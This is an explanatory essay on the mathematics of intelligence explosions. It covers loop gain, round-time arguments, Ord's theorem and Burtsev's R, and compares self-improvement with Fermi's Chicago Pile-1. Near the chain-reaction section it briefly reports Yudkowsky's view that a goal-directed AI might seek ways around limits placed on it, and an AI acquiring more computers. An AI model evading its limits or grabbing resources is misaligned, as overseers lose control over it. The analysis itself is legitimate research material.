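√*V* = (*s* + √(*s*² + 4)) / 2

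The solution is finite for every value of *s*. At *s* = 1, where the proportional model diverges, the speed-up has a limit of about 2.62. Allowing five hours instead of one would only raise *s* from 0.2 to 0.45, and the limit from 1.22 to 1.56.

Conversely, a faster search could in principle find disproportionately more optimisations, because some might be useful only in combination. If the gain grows with the square of search speed, the limit is finite only when *s* is 0.25 or less.

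| *s* | Limit if gains grow with the square root of speed | Limit if gains are proportional to speed | Limit if gains grow with the square of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.38 |
| 0.5 | 1.64 | 2 | None |
| 0.9 | 2.39 | 10 | None |
| 1 | 2.62 | None | None |
| 1.2 | 3.12 | None | None |
| 10 | 102 | None | None |

At *s* = 0.2, the three assumptions give similar answers because the compiler's speed changes so little that it hardly matters how gains depend on it. Yudkowsky's conclusion that the total gain would be modest is therefore fairly safe, even though the assumption behind the 25% is not. For larger values of *s*, how gains depend on the compiler's speed determines whether the total speed-up has a limit.

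The first few rounds can be misleading about that shape. With square-root gains and *s* = 10, successive rounds add 10, 23, 25, 19 and 11 times the original speed. Growth seems to be accelerating over the first three rounds, but the total levels off at 102 times the original speed. With squared gains and *s* = 0.3, the first four rounds add 0.30, 0.21, 0.17 and 0.17, so growth seems to be slowing. Then the additions start to rise, and after thirteen rounds the compiler is 88 times as fast. Forethought warns that returns measured over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about what happens outside that period.

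Gains could also grow much more slowly than the square root. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes an argument for an "intelligence fizzle", in which an AI that puts work *w* into improving itself gets back only log(*w*). If it reinvests that, it gets log(*w* + log(*w*)), and so on. With *w* = 100 and natural logarithms, the returns are 4.605, then 4.650, then 4.651, so reinvesting makes almost no difference. The argument is that many search problems, such as ordering instructions, need exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance.

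Yudkowsky described this as one of several positions and argued against it using human evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so returns to improving a brain do not seem to have fallen off that steeply. He admitted that the argument was greatly oversimplified. It is at best evidence about brains, and a compiler's search could still have logarithmic returns.

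### Gains can shrink without having a limit

Self-improvement can speed up a system without limit even if each gain is smaller than the last, though people often argue that it must level off. Suppose that a system gets 100% faster in the first round, then 50%, 33%, 25% and so on. Its speed is multiplied by 2/1, then 3/2, 4/3 and 5/4. Each numerator cancels the next denominator, so after *n* rounds the system is *n* + 1 times as fast as it was at the start.

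These speeds match the compiler's at *s* = 1. Every round adds the same fraction of the original speed, but a smaller percentage of the current speed than the round before. "Diminishing returns" can therefore describe either a process that is levelling off or one that is growing steadily, depending on the measure.

The total is bounded only if the gains shrink fast enough. The first two sequences in this table start with the same two gains.

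| Gain in each round | Speed-up after 4 rounds | Speed-up after 1,000 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 10%, 5%, 2.5% … (halving each time) | 1.42 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| 20%, 10%, 6.7%, 5% … (20% divided by the round number) | 1.48 | 4.3 | None |
| 100%, 50%, 33%, 25% … (100% divided by the round number) | 5 | 1,001 | None |

Repeated percentage gains compound to a finite total only if the percentages add up to a finite number. The halving gains add up to 40%, which compounds to about 46%. The sum of the gains in each of the other two rows exceeds any limit, given enough rounds. Chalmers used a halving sequence to show how diminishing returns could prevent an intelligence explosion. The objection depends on the halving, because intelligence might still grow without limit if the gains merely kept shrinking.

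This also means that a loop gain below 1 in every round does not guarantee a ceiling. Suppose that each round, a system adds its original speed divided by the round number, so that it adds 1, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Its loop gain is 1/2 in the second round, 2/3 in the third and 99/100 in the hundredth, always below 1 but getting closer to it. Forethought points out that additions like these have no finite total. A loop gain that stays below some fixed number less than 1, such as 0.9 or 0.99, does guarantee a ceiling.

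In practice, how high the limit is and how many rounds it takes to approach it may matter more than whether there is one. The system that adds 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on has no limit, but it takes 12,367 rounds to become eleven times as fast as it was at the start, and would need more than 10⁴² to become 100 times as fast. A compiler with *s* = 0.99 can never be more than 100 times as fast as it was at the start, but it passes eleven times in its eleventh round.

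## How long each round takes

The searching compiler spends an hour on every round. In other loops, a faster machine also finishes its rounds sooner, which can completely change the outcome. Round time is how long one round takes. Some authors call it generation time, a term from the study of populations and chain reactions.

Take the imaginary compiler that keeps all its improvements and gets another 20% faster every round. With an hour for each round, it would be about 80 times as fast after a day. Now suppose that each round ends when the compiler has tried a million arrangements, however long that takes. The first round takes 60 minutes. The new copy works 1.2 times as fast, so it needs only 50 minutes, and the copy after that needs about 42. Each round takes five sixths as long as the one before, so the round times form a geometric series:

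60 + 50 + 41.7 + 34.7 + … = 60 / (1 − 5/6) = 360 minutes

Infinitely many rounds would fit into six hours, and each would multiply the speed by 1.2. This is a finite-time singularity, meaning growth that would pass every finite level before a fixed time. The round times are summed in the same way as the gains were for the limiting speed-up, but a finite sum of gains means the compiler levels off, while a finite sum of round times means a singularity if the gains have no finite sum.

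### Solomonoff's model of computers that improve computers

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) applied this kind of reasoning to the whole computer industry. The computing power a dollar could buy was doubling about every four years. Solomonoff assumed that the rate of progress was proportional to the number of computer scientists, so the doubling time would fall to two years once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. Cheaper computers would then allow more artificial scientists, who would shorten the next doubling.

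The philosopher Toby Ord gives a simpler version in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, August 2026). In it, the researchers are programs that run on the computers they improve. Whenever the computers double in speed, the researchers do too, so the next doubling takes half as long.

| Doubling | Wait | Speed of computers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 |
| 2nd | 1 year | 4 |
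| 3rd | 6 months | 8 |
| 4th | 3 months | 16 |
| 10th | 34 hours | 1,024 |
| 20th | 2 minutes | about 1 million |

The waits add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years, at which point the model reaches a singularity. The researchers would experience every doubling as two years of work. But by the 20th doubling, factories would have to make and install a new generation of chips within two minutes, so the model must fail before then.

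The model also assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of research, although chip research has become much less productive over time. If each doubling needed 1.5 times as much research as the last, it would take three quarters as long, and the singularity would come after eight years instead of four. If each needed twice as much as the last, every doubling would take two years and growth would be exponential.

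In Solomonoff's equations, the date of the singularity depends on how much people spend on artificial scientists. If a year's spending could buy the equivalent of the whole human computer science community at the starting price, the singularity comes after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half. Solomonoff thought it very likely that the scientific community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years, which could mean a century's worth of inventions in a single year. He did not expect computing to become infinite.

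### Researchers running on their own chips

Yudkowsky compared the self-compiling compiler to a single bond, but in *Sustained Strong Recursion* he also described a much stronger loop, in which researchers run as software on the chips they design. The first doubling of chip speed takes 18 months. If the researchers move to the new chips at each doubling, the second takes nine months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so the total time approaches 36 months.

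Yudkowsky described the change as replacing *y* = *F*(*t*) with d*y*/d*t* = *F*(*y*). In the chip example, *F* gives the speed of computers after a given amount of research. Human researchers do one year of research per year, so after *t* years the speed is *F*(*t*). Researchers who run on the chips work at the chips' speed, so if *y* is the number of years of research they have done so far, *y* increases at the rate *F*(*y*).

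The table gives the result for several possible versions of *F*, where computers start at a speed of 1 and time is in years.

| Speed after *y* years of research | Speed after *t* years with human researchers | Speed after *t* years with researchers on the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Levels off at 1.25 | Levels off at 1.25 | Levels off at 1.25, slightly sooner |
| √(1 + *y*) | √(1 + *t*) | 1 + *t*/2 |
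| 1 + *y* | 1 + *t* | e^*t* (exponential) |
| (1 + *y*)² | (1 + *t*)² | 1/(1 − *t*)², with a singularity after one year |
| e^*y* | e^*t* | 1/(1 − *t*), with a singularity after one year |

The loop speeds up progress in every row, but it produces a singularity only in the last two. In the top row, the researchers never work more than 1.25 times as fast as they did at the start. Yudkowsky said self-optimising compilers don't take off because the loop gets stuck if *F* is flat or has a ceiling. A temporary plateau matters less. If human researchers would take ten years to get past a plateau in chip progress, researchers running 64 times as fast would take about eight weeks.

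Yudkowsky called the scenario unrealistic and thought it avoided the more interesting question of what smarter, rather than faster, researchers would do. The scenario was meant to show the difference between using computers and running on them. If the researchers who were software received chips 64 times as fast, their progress would immediately speed up 64 times. Yudkowsky guessed that if Intel's engineers had computers from ten years in the future, chips might double in 17 months instead of 18.

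That guess was probably too low. A reader who had worked at Intel replied that progress there was probably close to proportional to computing power, because the engineers relied on simulations to design chips and manufacturing processes. Yudkowsky admitted he hadn't known how heavily the engineers depended on simulations. Intel's loop may therefore have been stronger than he thought, even though its researchers were human.

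Hanson's more general objection was that if "adding a recursion" means changing the growth equation in this way, it is an open question which AIs would do it. He also called the model "extremely stark", because it leaves out things that even the simplest standard models of economic growth include. He could not see how Yudkowsky could call Engelbart's team "not recursive enough" if an equation either has recursion or lacks it.

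Yudkowsky replied that recursion is a difference between two versions of a system, and that a push such as much more computing power can reveal it. This answers the question about Engelbart, because a system's response to the push can be large or small. But it doesn't show which AIs would respond strongly, so it doesn't answer Hanson's main objection.

### How weak the feedback can be

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) found that a singularity needs much less feedback than Solomonoff's model has. He first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers, but decided this was "surely too optimistic" because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. He then tried weaker assumptions and was surprised to find that a singularity still occurs if computing power grows only with the square of knowledge.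 This could happen if the speed of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge. If computing power is just proportional to knowledge, growth is only exponential.

Many recent models of AI progress use a general form of this equation:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*

Here *A* is the system's ability, d*A*/d*t* is how quickly it improves, and *k* sets the overall pace. The exponent *r* measures how strongly greater ability speeds up further improvement. When *A* doubles, improvement becomes 2^*r* times as fast, but the next doubling requires twice as large an increase in *A*, so it takes 2/2^*r* times as long as the one before. If *r* is above 1, this ratio is below 1 and the doubling times have a finite sum.

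| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time to singularity if the first doubling takes 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | None |
| 1 | 1 | None |
| 1.01 | 0.993 | about 290 years |
| 1.1 | 0.933 | about 30 years |
| 1.5 | 0.707 | 6.8 years |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 years |

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, pointed out that as the exponent falls towards 1, the singularity moves further into the future but disappears only when the exponent is exactly 1. In practice, growth with an exponent of 1.01 looks almost the same as exponential growth for decades.

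Moravec also found that growth can be faster than any exponential without reaching a singularity, for example if *A* improves at the rate *A*(1 + log *A*). The doubling times then shrink roughly in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum has no limit. Ord suggests that a similar equation could arise if *A* researchers each contribute in proportion to log *A* because they learn a little from one another, which makes total progress proportional to *A* log *A*. According to Ord, the futurist Ray Kurzweil thought this form more plausible than an exponent above 1, because it was hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

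### Why rounds of fixed length never reach a singularity

These equations assume that every improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next one. But an AI developer may have to finish training a new model before the model can help with research. Ord compares this to a microphone that picks up sound from a speaker 30 metres away. The volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart, which is how long the sound takes to reach the microphone. That delay is too short to matter much, but a round of AI development can last months or years.

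Suppose that a system starts with an ability of 1 and improves at the rate *A*² per year. If it improves continuously, it reaches a singularity after one year. Now suppose that it improves in rounds of one year, and that each round adds *A*². Its ability at the end of each year is then:

2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442, …

This is much faster than exponential growth, but the ability is still finite at the end of every year. Larger gains would not change that, because only finitely many rounds fit before any date. The same is true if each round takes one day, or if rounds keep getting shorter but never take less than a second.

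Round time and doubling time are easy to confuse. In this example, ability doubles in the first year and grows 1,807-fold in the fifth, when it doubles every 34 days on average. The doubling time keeps falling towards zero, but each round still takes a year. Ord therefore argues that a shrinking doubling time shows that growth is faster than exponential, but not that it is heading for a singularity.

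### Ord's theorem

For a singularity, the rounds must get shorter quickly enough. Let *T*ₙ be the length of round *n*, and Δ*A*ₙ the ability that it adds. Ord proves that growth has a finite-time singularity if and only if

Σ *T*ₙ is finite and Σ Δ*A*ₙ = ∞

If the round times add up to a finite number, the system completes infinitely many rounds by a fixed date. Those rounds carry it past every finite level if the gains add up without bound, but leave it below a ceiling if the gains have a finite sum. If the round times have no finite sum, only finitely many rounds happen before any given date.

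Doing very well on one condition cannot make up for failing the other. Ord illustrates this with two extreme examples, in which both systems start with an ability of 1 and their first round takes a year.

| | Meets both conditions | Fails the condition on round times |
|---|---|---|
| Length of round *n*, in years | 1/*n*^1.01 | 1/*n* |
| Effect of round *n* | Adds 1/*n* | Multiplies *A* by 2^*A* |
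| Singularity | After about 101 years | None |
| Ability after four rounds, or about two years | about 3 | A number with 620 digits |

The first system heads for a singularity because its gains, though they keep shrinking, add up without limit, while its round times have a finite sum. The second system's gains are enormous, but it never reaches a singularity because its round times add up without limit. Even so, the second system's growth would be far more dramatic to live through. After 50 years, the first system would have gained only about 70 times its original ability. The theorem is useful for finding mistakes in arguments that growth must become infinite, but not for predicting how much a system will improve in the next few years.

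An ordinary self-compiling compiler meets neither condition. Its gains stop after the second build, and its round time falls from 100 seconds to about 83 and stays there. Solomonoff's model meets both only if people or machines can keep halving the time it takes to produce faster computers.

### When rounds cannot get any shorter

Ord thinks it very unlikely that round times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI might need only seconds to improve its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Finding a better way to train a model takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* likewise expects the shortest delays in software and the longest in chip production, which requires new factories.

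The fastest loops also cover only a small part of what makes an AI better. Ord expects that a model repeatedly rewriting its own scaffold would soon run out of useful changes if the model itself stayed the same. To keep improving, it would have to go through the slower loops too.

To see what a minimum round time does, suppose that every round makes an AI 20% more capable. The first round takes 12 months, and each later round takes 10% less time than the last. Without a minimum, the round times add up to 120 months, so there would be a singularity after ten years. If no round can take less than a month, the AI reaches that minimum after about nine years, when it is 80 times as capable as at the start. At the ten-year mark it is about 410 times as capable. From then on it improves about ninefold every year, which is very fast but is ordinary exponential growth.

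Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could plausibly go through four phases like these:

1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the research and round times fall, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. Round times reach their minimum, and growth settles at a much faster exponential rate.
4. The AI approaches a ceiling on its ability, and growth levels off.

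This sequence assumes that each round improves the AI by a constant percentage. If each round added a constant amount instead, growth would be linear once rounds reached their minimum time. The ceiling could also come early enough to cut the sequence short. We don't know the minimum round time or the ceiling, so we can't use the sequence to predict how capable the AI would be by the end.

The need to train new models is one reason each round has a minimum length, and *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* estimates how much this would slow progress. In this rough research note, published by Forethought in March 2025, Tom Davidson considers AI that has fully automated AI research. If training runs initially last 100 days, the explosion takes about three times as long as it would without retraining, and more than ten months except under very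 extreme assumptions. With 30-day runs, it takes about twice as long, and usually more than seven months. Davidson concludes that retraining would slow the acceleration but not prevent it.

This is compatible with Ord's argument. Progress can accelerate as long as developers can shorten their training runs, but Ord expects those runs to reach a minimum length eventually. A delay of several months could still matter a great deal to anyone trying to respond.

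### Recognising a singularity from measurements

Ord's warning that measurements over a limited period cannot settle the question applies to growth rates too. Suppose an AI improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. In many economic models, this would be a sign of a coming singularity, because all faster-than-exponential growth in those models ends in one. But if the monthly rate keeps rising by 10 percentage points, ability grows roughly as e^(0.05*t*²), where *t* is in months. It would be over a thousand times its starting level after a year, but would remain finite at every later date.

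Measuring round times has the same problem. Rounds of 12, 10.8 and 9.7 months fit a series that adds up to ten years, but they also fit one in which rounds level off at six months. Ord still recommends measuring round times, and suggests that governments might require leading AI developers to report them. The reports could show whether rounds were getting shorter, and an engineer might identify which steps would be hard to speed up further.

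The choice of measure matters too. An AI that makes a mistake on one task in 100 completes about 100 tasks per mistake. If it stops making mistakes, that number becomes infinite, although its success rate has only risen from 99% to 100%. Ord makes a similar point about the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of tasks that an AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks in the test, but the AI might still be worse than people at other things.

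Whether growth is exponential depends on the scale, but changing to a logarithmic scale does not remove a singularity. If a quantity grows past every finite level before a certain date, its logarithm does too. This partly answers Chalmers's worry that an argument about intelligence might work on one scale and fail on another.

Progress could also become dangerously fast without any singularity, or even any acceleration after an initial jump. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times as fast and keeps it at that pace. If *A*(*t*) is the ability that human researchers would have reached after *t* years, the new path is *A*(10*t*), and each year brings a decade of progress. A technology that used to double every two years would then improve 32-fold every year.

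## The comparison with a nuclear chain reaction

Physicists can measure both the loop gain and the round time of a nuclear chain reaction. Writers have compared thinking machines to chain reactions since 1950. The same arithmetic describes the searching compiler, but a chain reaction can repeat its step many more times before conditions change.

### Fission and the multiplication factor

A neutron is one of the particles that make up the nucleus of an atom. When a neutron hits a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus can split in two, which physicists call fission. The split releases energy and a few new neutrons, 2.4 on average (Nave, *Control Rods for Fission Reactors*). Each new neutron may split another nucleus, but many escape through the surface of the uranium or hit atoms that absorb them without splitting.

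The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. Neutrons from one generation of fissions cause the next generation. If *k* is 0.5, then 1,000 fissions lead to 500, then 250, and the reaction dies out. If *k* is 2, they lead to 2,000, then 4,000. So *k* is the loop gain of a chain reaction. Physicists call a reaction subcritical when *k* is below 1, critical when it is exactly 1 and supercritical when it is above 1. Engineers can raise *k* by adding uranium, so that fewer neutrons escape, or by removing materials that absorb neutrons. In uranium-235, *k* can't go above 2.4, the average number of neutrons each fission releases.

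### A steady source of neutrons

Below *k* = 1, a reaction dies out only if no new neutrons arrive. *Subcritical Multiplication Factor*, a page from a US government training handbook, describes a reactor with *k* = 0.6 and a source that adds 100 neutrons in every generation. The first generation has 100 neutrons. The second has 160, with 100 from the source and 60 from fission. The next three have 196, 218 and 231, and the number eventually levels off at 250.

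If *S* is the number of neutrons that the source adds and *N*(*n*) is the total in generation *n*, the rule is

*N*(*n*+1) = *S* + *k* · *N*(*n*)

This is the same rule as the searching compiler's, with *k* in place of *s* and the source *S* in place of the compiler's original speed. The reactor's total therefore approaches *S* multiplied by 1/(1 − *k*), the same formula as the compiler's limiting speed-up.

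The US Department of Energy's *Effect Of Reactivity Changes On Subcritical Multiplication* (1993) works out a second case. With *k* = 0.986, the reactor multiplies its source by 71.4, so a source of 1,000 neutrons per second produces a level of 71,400. This reactor is also subcritical, so the reaction would die out without the source.

When *k* is very close to 1, the difference between values just below and just above 1 takes thousands of generations to become obvious. The table gives the number of neutrons as a multiple of the source.

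| Generations | *k* = 0.9994 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1.0006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97 | 100 | 103 |
| 1,000 | 752 | 1,000 | 1,370 |
| 10,000 | 1,663 | 10,000 | about 670,000 |
| 20,000 | 1,667 | 20,000 | about 270 million |

With *k* = 0.9994, the number of neutrons approaches 1/0.0006, or about 1,667, times the source. With *k* = 1.0006, it grows without limit and, once the source is negligible by comparison, doubles about every 1,155 generations, because 1.0006¹¹⁵⁵ is about 2.

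### Chicago Pile-1

The physicist Enrico Fermi's team achieved a value of 1.0006 in Chicago Pile-1, the first nuclear reactor. The team built it in late 1942 in a squash court at the University of Chicago, using uranium and nearly 400 tons of graphite bricks. Graphite slows neutrons down, which makes them more likely to split uranium-235. According to the Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), the scientists had already built thirty smaller, subcritical piles to measure how their materials behaved.

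Fermi's team added the graphite and uranium in layers, and each layer raised *k*. Uranium emits a few neutrons by itself, which gave the pile a steady source. The team measured the neutron level at the pile's centre every night. Fermi (1952) reported these results in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*.

| Layers | Neutron level (counts per minute) | Radius squared ÷ neutron level |
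|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 47 | 1,940 | 52 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | No limit | – |

The neutron level grows without limit as *k* approaches 1, and it's hard to tell exactly where that will happen from a steeply rising curve. The team used the last column instead. A larger pile has a higher neutron level anyway, roughly in proportion to the square of its radius, so they divided the squared radius by the level. The result falls to zero at the critical point, so by extending the curve to zero they could predict, while the pile was still safely subcritical, that it would become critical at about the 56th layer. They kept strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, in the pile as it got close, and stopped building after layer 57.

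In principle, one could test other loops in a similar way, by giving the loop a steady push, measuring the response and watching whether the reciprocal of the response heads for zero. The test worked in Chicago because each layer changed *k* by a small and fairly regular amount.

On 2 December, a physicist pulled the last cadmium rod out of the pile in steps while a pen recorded the neutron level. After each step the line climbed and then levelled off, as expected when *k* is below 1, and Fermi correctly predicted where it would level off. In the afternoon he ordered the rod out by another foot and told a colleague, "The trace will climb and continue to climb. It will not level off." The reaction grew for 28 minutes before Fermi had it stopped. By then the pile was producing about half a watt, according to the Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical*.

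### Why the pile grew slowly

Fermi reported that the neutron level doubled about once a minute with all the cadmium out (Yudkowsky gives two minutes). At 1,155 generations per doubling, Fermi's figure means about 19 generations a second, which is very slow for neutrons. Most neutrons from a fission, called prompt neutrons, appear within a trillionth of a second. But the fragments of the split nucleus emit a small share of the neutrons later. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, puts these delayed neutrons at about 0.7% of the total, and the slowest group takes nearly a minute for half of its neutrons to appear.

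In Nave's example, a reaction with *k* = 1.001 and a generation time of a thousandth of a second would double in 0.7 seconds. If 0.65% of the neutrons are delayed by an average of 14 seconds, the average generation takes 92 times as long and the reaction doubles in 64 seconds, which is slow enough for mechanical controls to respond.

In Chicago Pile-1, prompt neutrons alone could not have kept the reaction going. Yudkowsky takes the delayed share as 0.6%, which makes *k* for prompt neutrons 1.0006 × 0.994 = 0.9946. Each chain of prompt neutrons therefore died out, but only after one neutron had become a total of about 185. The fissions in each chain also released an average of about 1.11 delayed neutrons, each of which started another chain. So the pile had a fast loop with a gain just below 1, inside a slow loop with a gain of 1.11 and a round time of roughly 14 seconds. By this calculation,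 the reaction should have doubled about every 90 seconds, which is between Fermi's figure and Yudkowsky's.

The delays made the pile easy to control. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the atomic bomb project, Smyth reports that the neutron level took about four hours to double when a rod was one centimetre beyond the critical position. Fermi found that an operator could hold the level steady by hand, moving the rod a centimetre or two now and then. The main disturbance was the weather, because changes in air pressure shifted *k*.

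If *k* had risen above about 1.006, the prompt neutrons could have sustained the reaction without the delayed ones. Yudkowsky says that the reaction in a pile with *k* = 1.0006 for prompt neutrons alone would have doubled every tenth of a second. That is hundreds of times as fast as in Chicago Pile-1, though *k* would have been only 0.6% higher. All the reactors of early 1945 relied on delayed neutrons, according to *Critical Assemblies* (2021), but a nuclear weapon has to work on prompt neutrons alone.

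### Supercritical minds and machines

Turing (1950) used the comparison in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, while discussing the objection that a machine can only do what people tell it. A person might put an idea into a machine, which would respond and then go quiet. Turing compared this to a neutron entering an atomic pile below critical size. In a large enough pile, the disturbance from one neutron would probably grow until it destroyed the pile.

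Turing thought most human minds were subcritical, because an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. He thought a small proportion were supercritical and might develop one idea into a whole theory. He then asked whether a machine could be made supercritical, but did not claim to have shown that it could, and described such passages as "recitations tending to produce belief". In Turing's version, ideas multiply but the mind that has them stays the same. Good, who had worked with Turing on early computers, went further in 1965 with an argument in which the machine's ability to design machines also grows.

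In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky applied *k* to what he called "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI does some thinking, uses the results to get faster computers or better algorithms, and can then do more thinking. The question is whether a unit of improvement pays for more or less than one further unit. Yudkowsky said he was using the pile only as a simple illustration, and that an intelligence explosion need not resemble one. He described three possible outcomes:

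- **Fizzle (*k* below 1).** Returns fall so steeply that reinvesting them adds almost nothing.
- **Combustion (*k* slightly above 1).** AI speeds up economic growth gradually. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, and on this view AI would shorten its doubling time, perhaps to between a month and a year.
- **Explosion (*k* for prompt neutrons far above 1).** An AI improves itself quickly by rewriting its own software or getting access to more computers, without first having to wait for new chip factories.

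The word "prompt" matters in the last case because software changes take effect quickly, like prompt neutrons, while new factories are more like delayed ones. An AI that needed new chips for every improvement could have a loop gain above 1 and still grow slowly enough for people to react.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that Fermi could predict when the neutron count would stop levelling off because he understood what neutrons do in uranium. If he had kept adding bricks and assumed the count would level off each time, he could have caused a disaster. Nobody understood thinking well enough to make a similar calculation for AI, so Yudkowsky hoped only to settle broader questions, such as which of the three outcomes was most likely.

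### Hanson's reply and the size of the pile

Hanson replied to this kind of argument that growth comes from many parties improving one another's tools. Yudkowsky attributed the combustion view to him but noted that Hanson had not confirmed the description. On this view, no single AI contributes more than a tiny fraction of progress in computer science, just as no single person does. An AI working alone would compete with the combined output of billions of people and their machines, so most of its improvements would come from outside.

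Chicago Pile-1 illustrates Hanson's point well. One lump of uranium is subcritical because nearly all its neutrons escape. The pile became critical because neutrons that left one lump could split atoms in another. Similarly, a company's improvements to its tools may help other companies more than they help it build its own next tool, so the economy could have a loop gain above 1 even though each company's is far below 1. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how large a system must be to sustain its own growth.

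Yudkowsky's argument for a small system was that farming, science and computers made people more productive, but nobody could use those gains to speed up their own neurons. An AI could use its gains to improve itself directly. This is a good reason not to assume that AI will grow only as fast as past economies did. But it doesn't show that one AI could do without everyone else's improvements, and past growth can't settle the matter, because no past inventor could redesign their own brain.

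### Why *k* stays constant in uranium

The main weakness of the comparison is that successive neutrons meet nearly the same fuel. Ten days after the first test, the team ran Chicago Pile-1 at about 200 watts for roughly 45 minutes. The energy released per fission implies that this run split fewer than one in ten billion of the pile's uranium-235 atoms. The last neutron had practically the same chance of causing a fission as the first, so *k* could stay constant over very many generations.

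An optimisation uses up the opportunity it exploits. Once a compiler has moved a repeated calculation out of a loop, the next improvement has to come from somewhere else. If the best opportunities are used first, the loop gain falls with each round.

For example, suppose the first round adds 10 points of speed and the loop gain starts at 1.5 but falls by 10% each round. The next rounds add 15, 20, 25 and 27 points, then 26, 23 and 19. The total levels off at about 197 points. With a constant loop gain of 1.5, the total would grow without limit, but after three rounds the two totals differ by about 2 points.

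Chain reactions also lose their gain eventually. An operator can end one by pushing in a control rod, as Fermi's team did to stop the pile. If nobody does, Nave explains, a reactor gradually uses up its uranium-235 and builds up by-products that absorb neutrons. Operators compensate by pulling the rods further out, until they have to replace the fuel. A bomb's reaction ends much sooner because the energy blows the uranium apart, neutrons escape through the widening gaps, and *k* falls below 1. In the first uranium bomb, this happened while most of the uranium was still unsplit.

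The bomb also shows that knowing a loop must run out isn't reassuring by itself. Yudkowsky puts *k* in a nuclear explosion at about 2.3. At that rate, a single fission leads to as many fissions as there are atoms in a kilogram of uranium in fewer than 70 generations. A self-improving system that is certain to stop improving could likewise change enormously first, depending on how many rounds it completes while its loop gain is above 1. Yudkowsky also pointed out that AI is harder to stop than a reactor, because an AI with goals of its own might look for ways around whatever was limiting it, whereas uranium does not push a control rod back out.

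### A version in which the gain can change

Burtsev's 2026 model keeps the threshold at 1 but allows the gain to change as AI improves. It describes a whole research system, including the people in it, and its equivalent of *k* is

R = χ*a*/σ

Burtsev measures improvement by how much less it costs AI to complete a fixed set of tasks to the same standard. The three symbols then have these meanings:

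- ***a*** is the gain from better AI. It is the percentage by which a 1% improvement in AI would raise the productivity of AI research if nothing got in the way.
- **χ** (chi) is the fraction of that gain that survives the research process, from 0 to 1. Some of it disappears when the AI's ideas fail in testing, wait for human review or never reach the next model.
- **σ** (sigma) is the rate at which progress gets harder. It is the percentage by which a 1% improvement lowers research productivity, because the next advance is more difficult to find.

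Suppose *a* is 3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 2. A 1% improvement in AI could raise research productivity by 3%, but half of that is lost, so the gain is 1.5%. Harder problems lower productivity by 2%. R is therefore 1.5/2 = 0.75, and research slows down slightly. If the laboratory reduces its losses so that χ is 0.8, the gain becomes 2.4%, R is 1.2, and research speeds up. The laboratory can do this without removing people from the process. χ can be high if people check and use the AI's work efficiently, while a fully automatic system can have a low χ if its results keep failing tests.

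When *a*, χ and σ are constant and improvements take effect immediately, Burtsev's model is a case of the equation d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*, where *k* only sets the pace. The exponent *r* equals 1 + χ*a* − σ, so it is above 1 exactly when R is above 1. If R is below 1, AI improves by a smaller percentage each year but can keep improving without limit, whereas the compiler has a ceiling when *s* is below 1.

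Progress can be fast even when R is below 1, because the speed of research also depends on how many people and computers are doing it. In Burtsev's baseline scenario, AI gives no help to research and takes 24 years to get halfway to the limit of current methods. Doubling the research effort would cut that to 12 years, but R would still be zero. Similarly, a subcritical reactor can have a high neutron level if it has a strong neutron source. Researchers would have to measure the gain and the growing difficulty over several rounds of development to find out whether a loop's R is above or below 1.

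Delay limits how fast a loop can grow, even when R is well above 1. Burtsev uses τ (tau) for the time between an improvement in AI and the resulting increase in research productivity. Adding researchers speeds up growth, but a small extra improvement can at most multiply by R in each period of length τ. Growing faster than that would require developers to shorten τ or raise R. If R is 1.2 and τ is half a year, the improvement can grow by at most 44% a year. At this limit, R works exactly like *k* in a chain reaction, and τ is the generation time.

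### How a supercritical period ends

Burtsev assumes that any set of research methods has a limit, and that σ rises towards infinity as AI approaches it. R must then fall below 1 before AI reaches the limit. But χ may rise at first, as better AI produces work that laboratories can use more easily. R can therefore start below 1, rise above it for a while and then fall back below 1.

The table compares five scenarios that differ only in *a*. The highest values of R follow from Burtsev's formulas. Burtsev labels the halfway point artificial general intelligence (competence across many kinds of work) and the four-fifths point superintelligence.

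| *a* | Highest value of R | Years to get halfway to the limit | Years to get four fifths of the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21 | 74 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 13 | 25 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11 |
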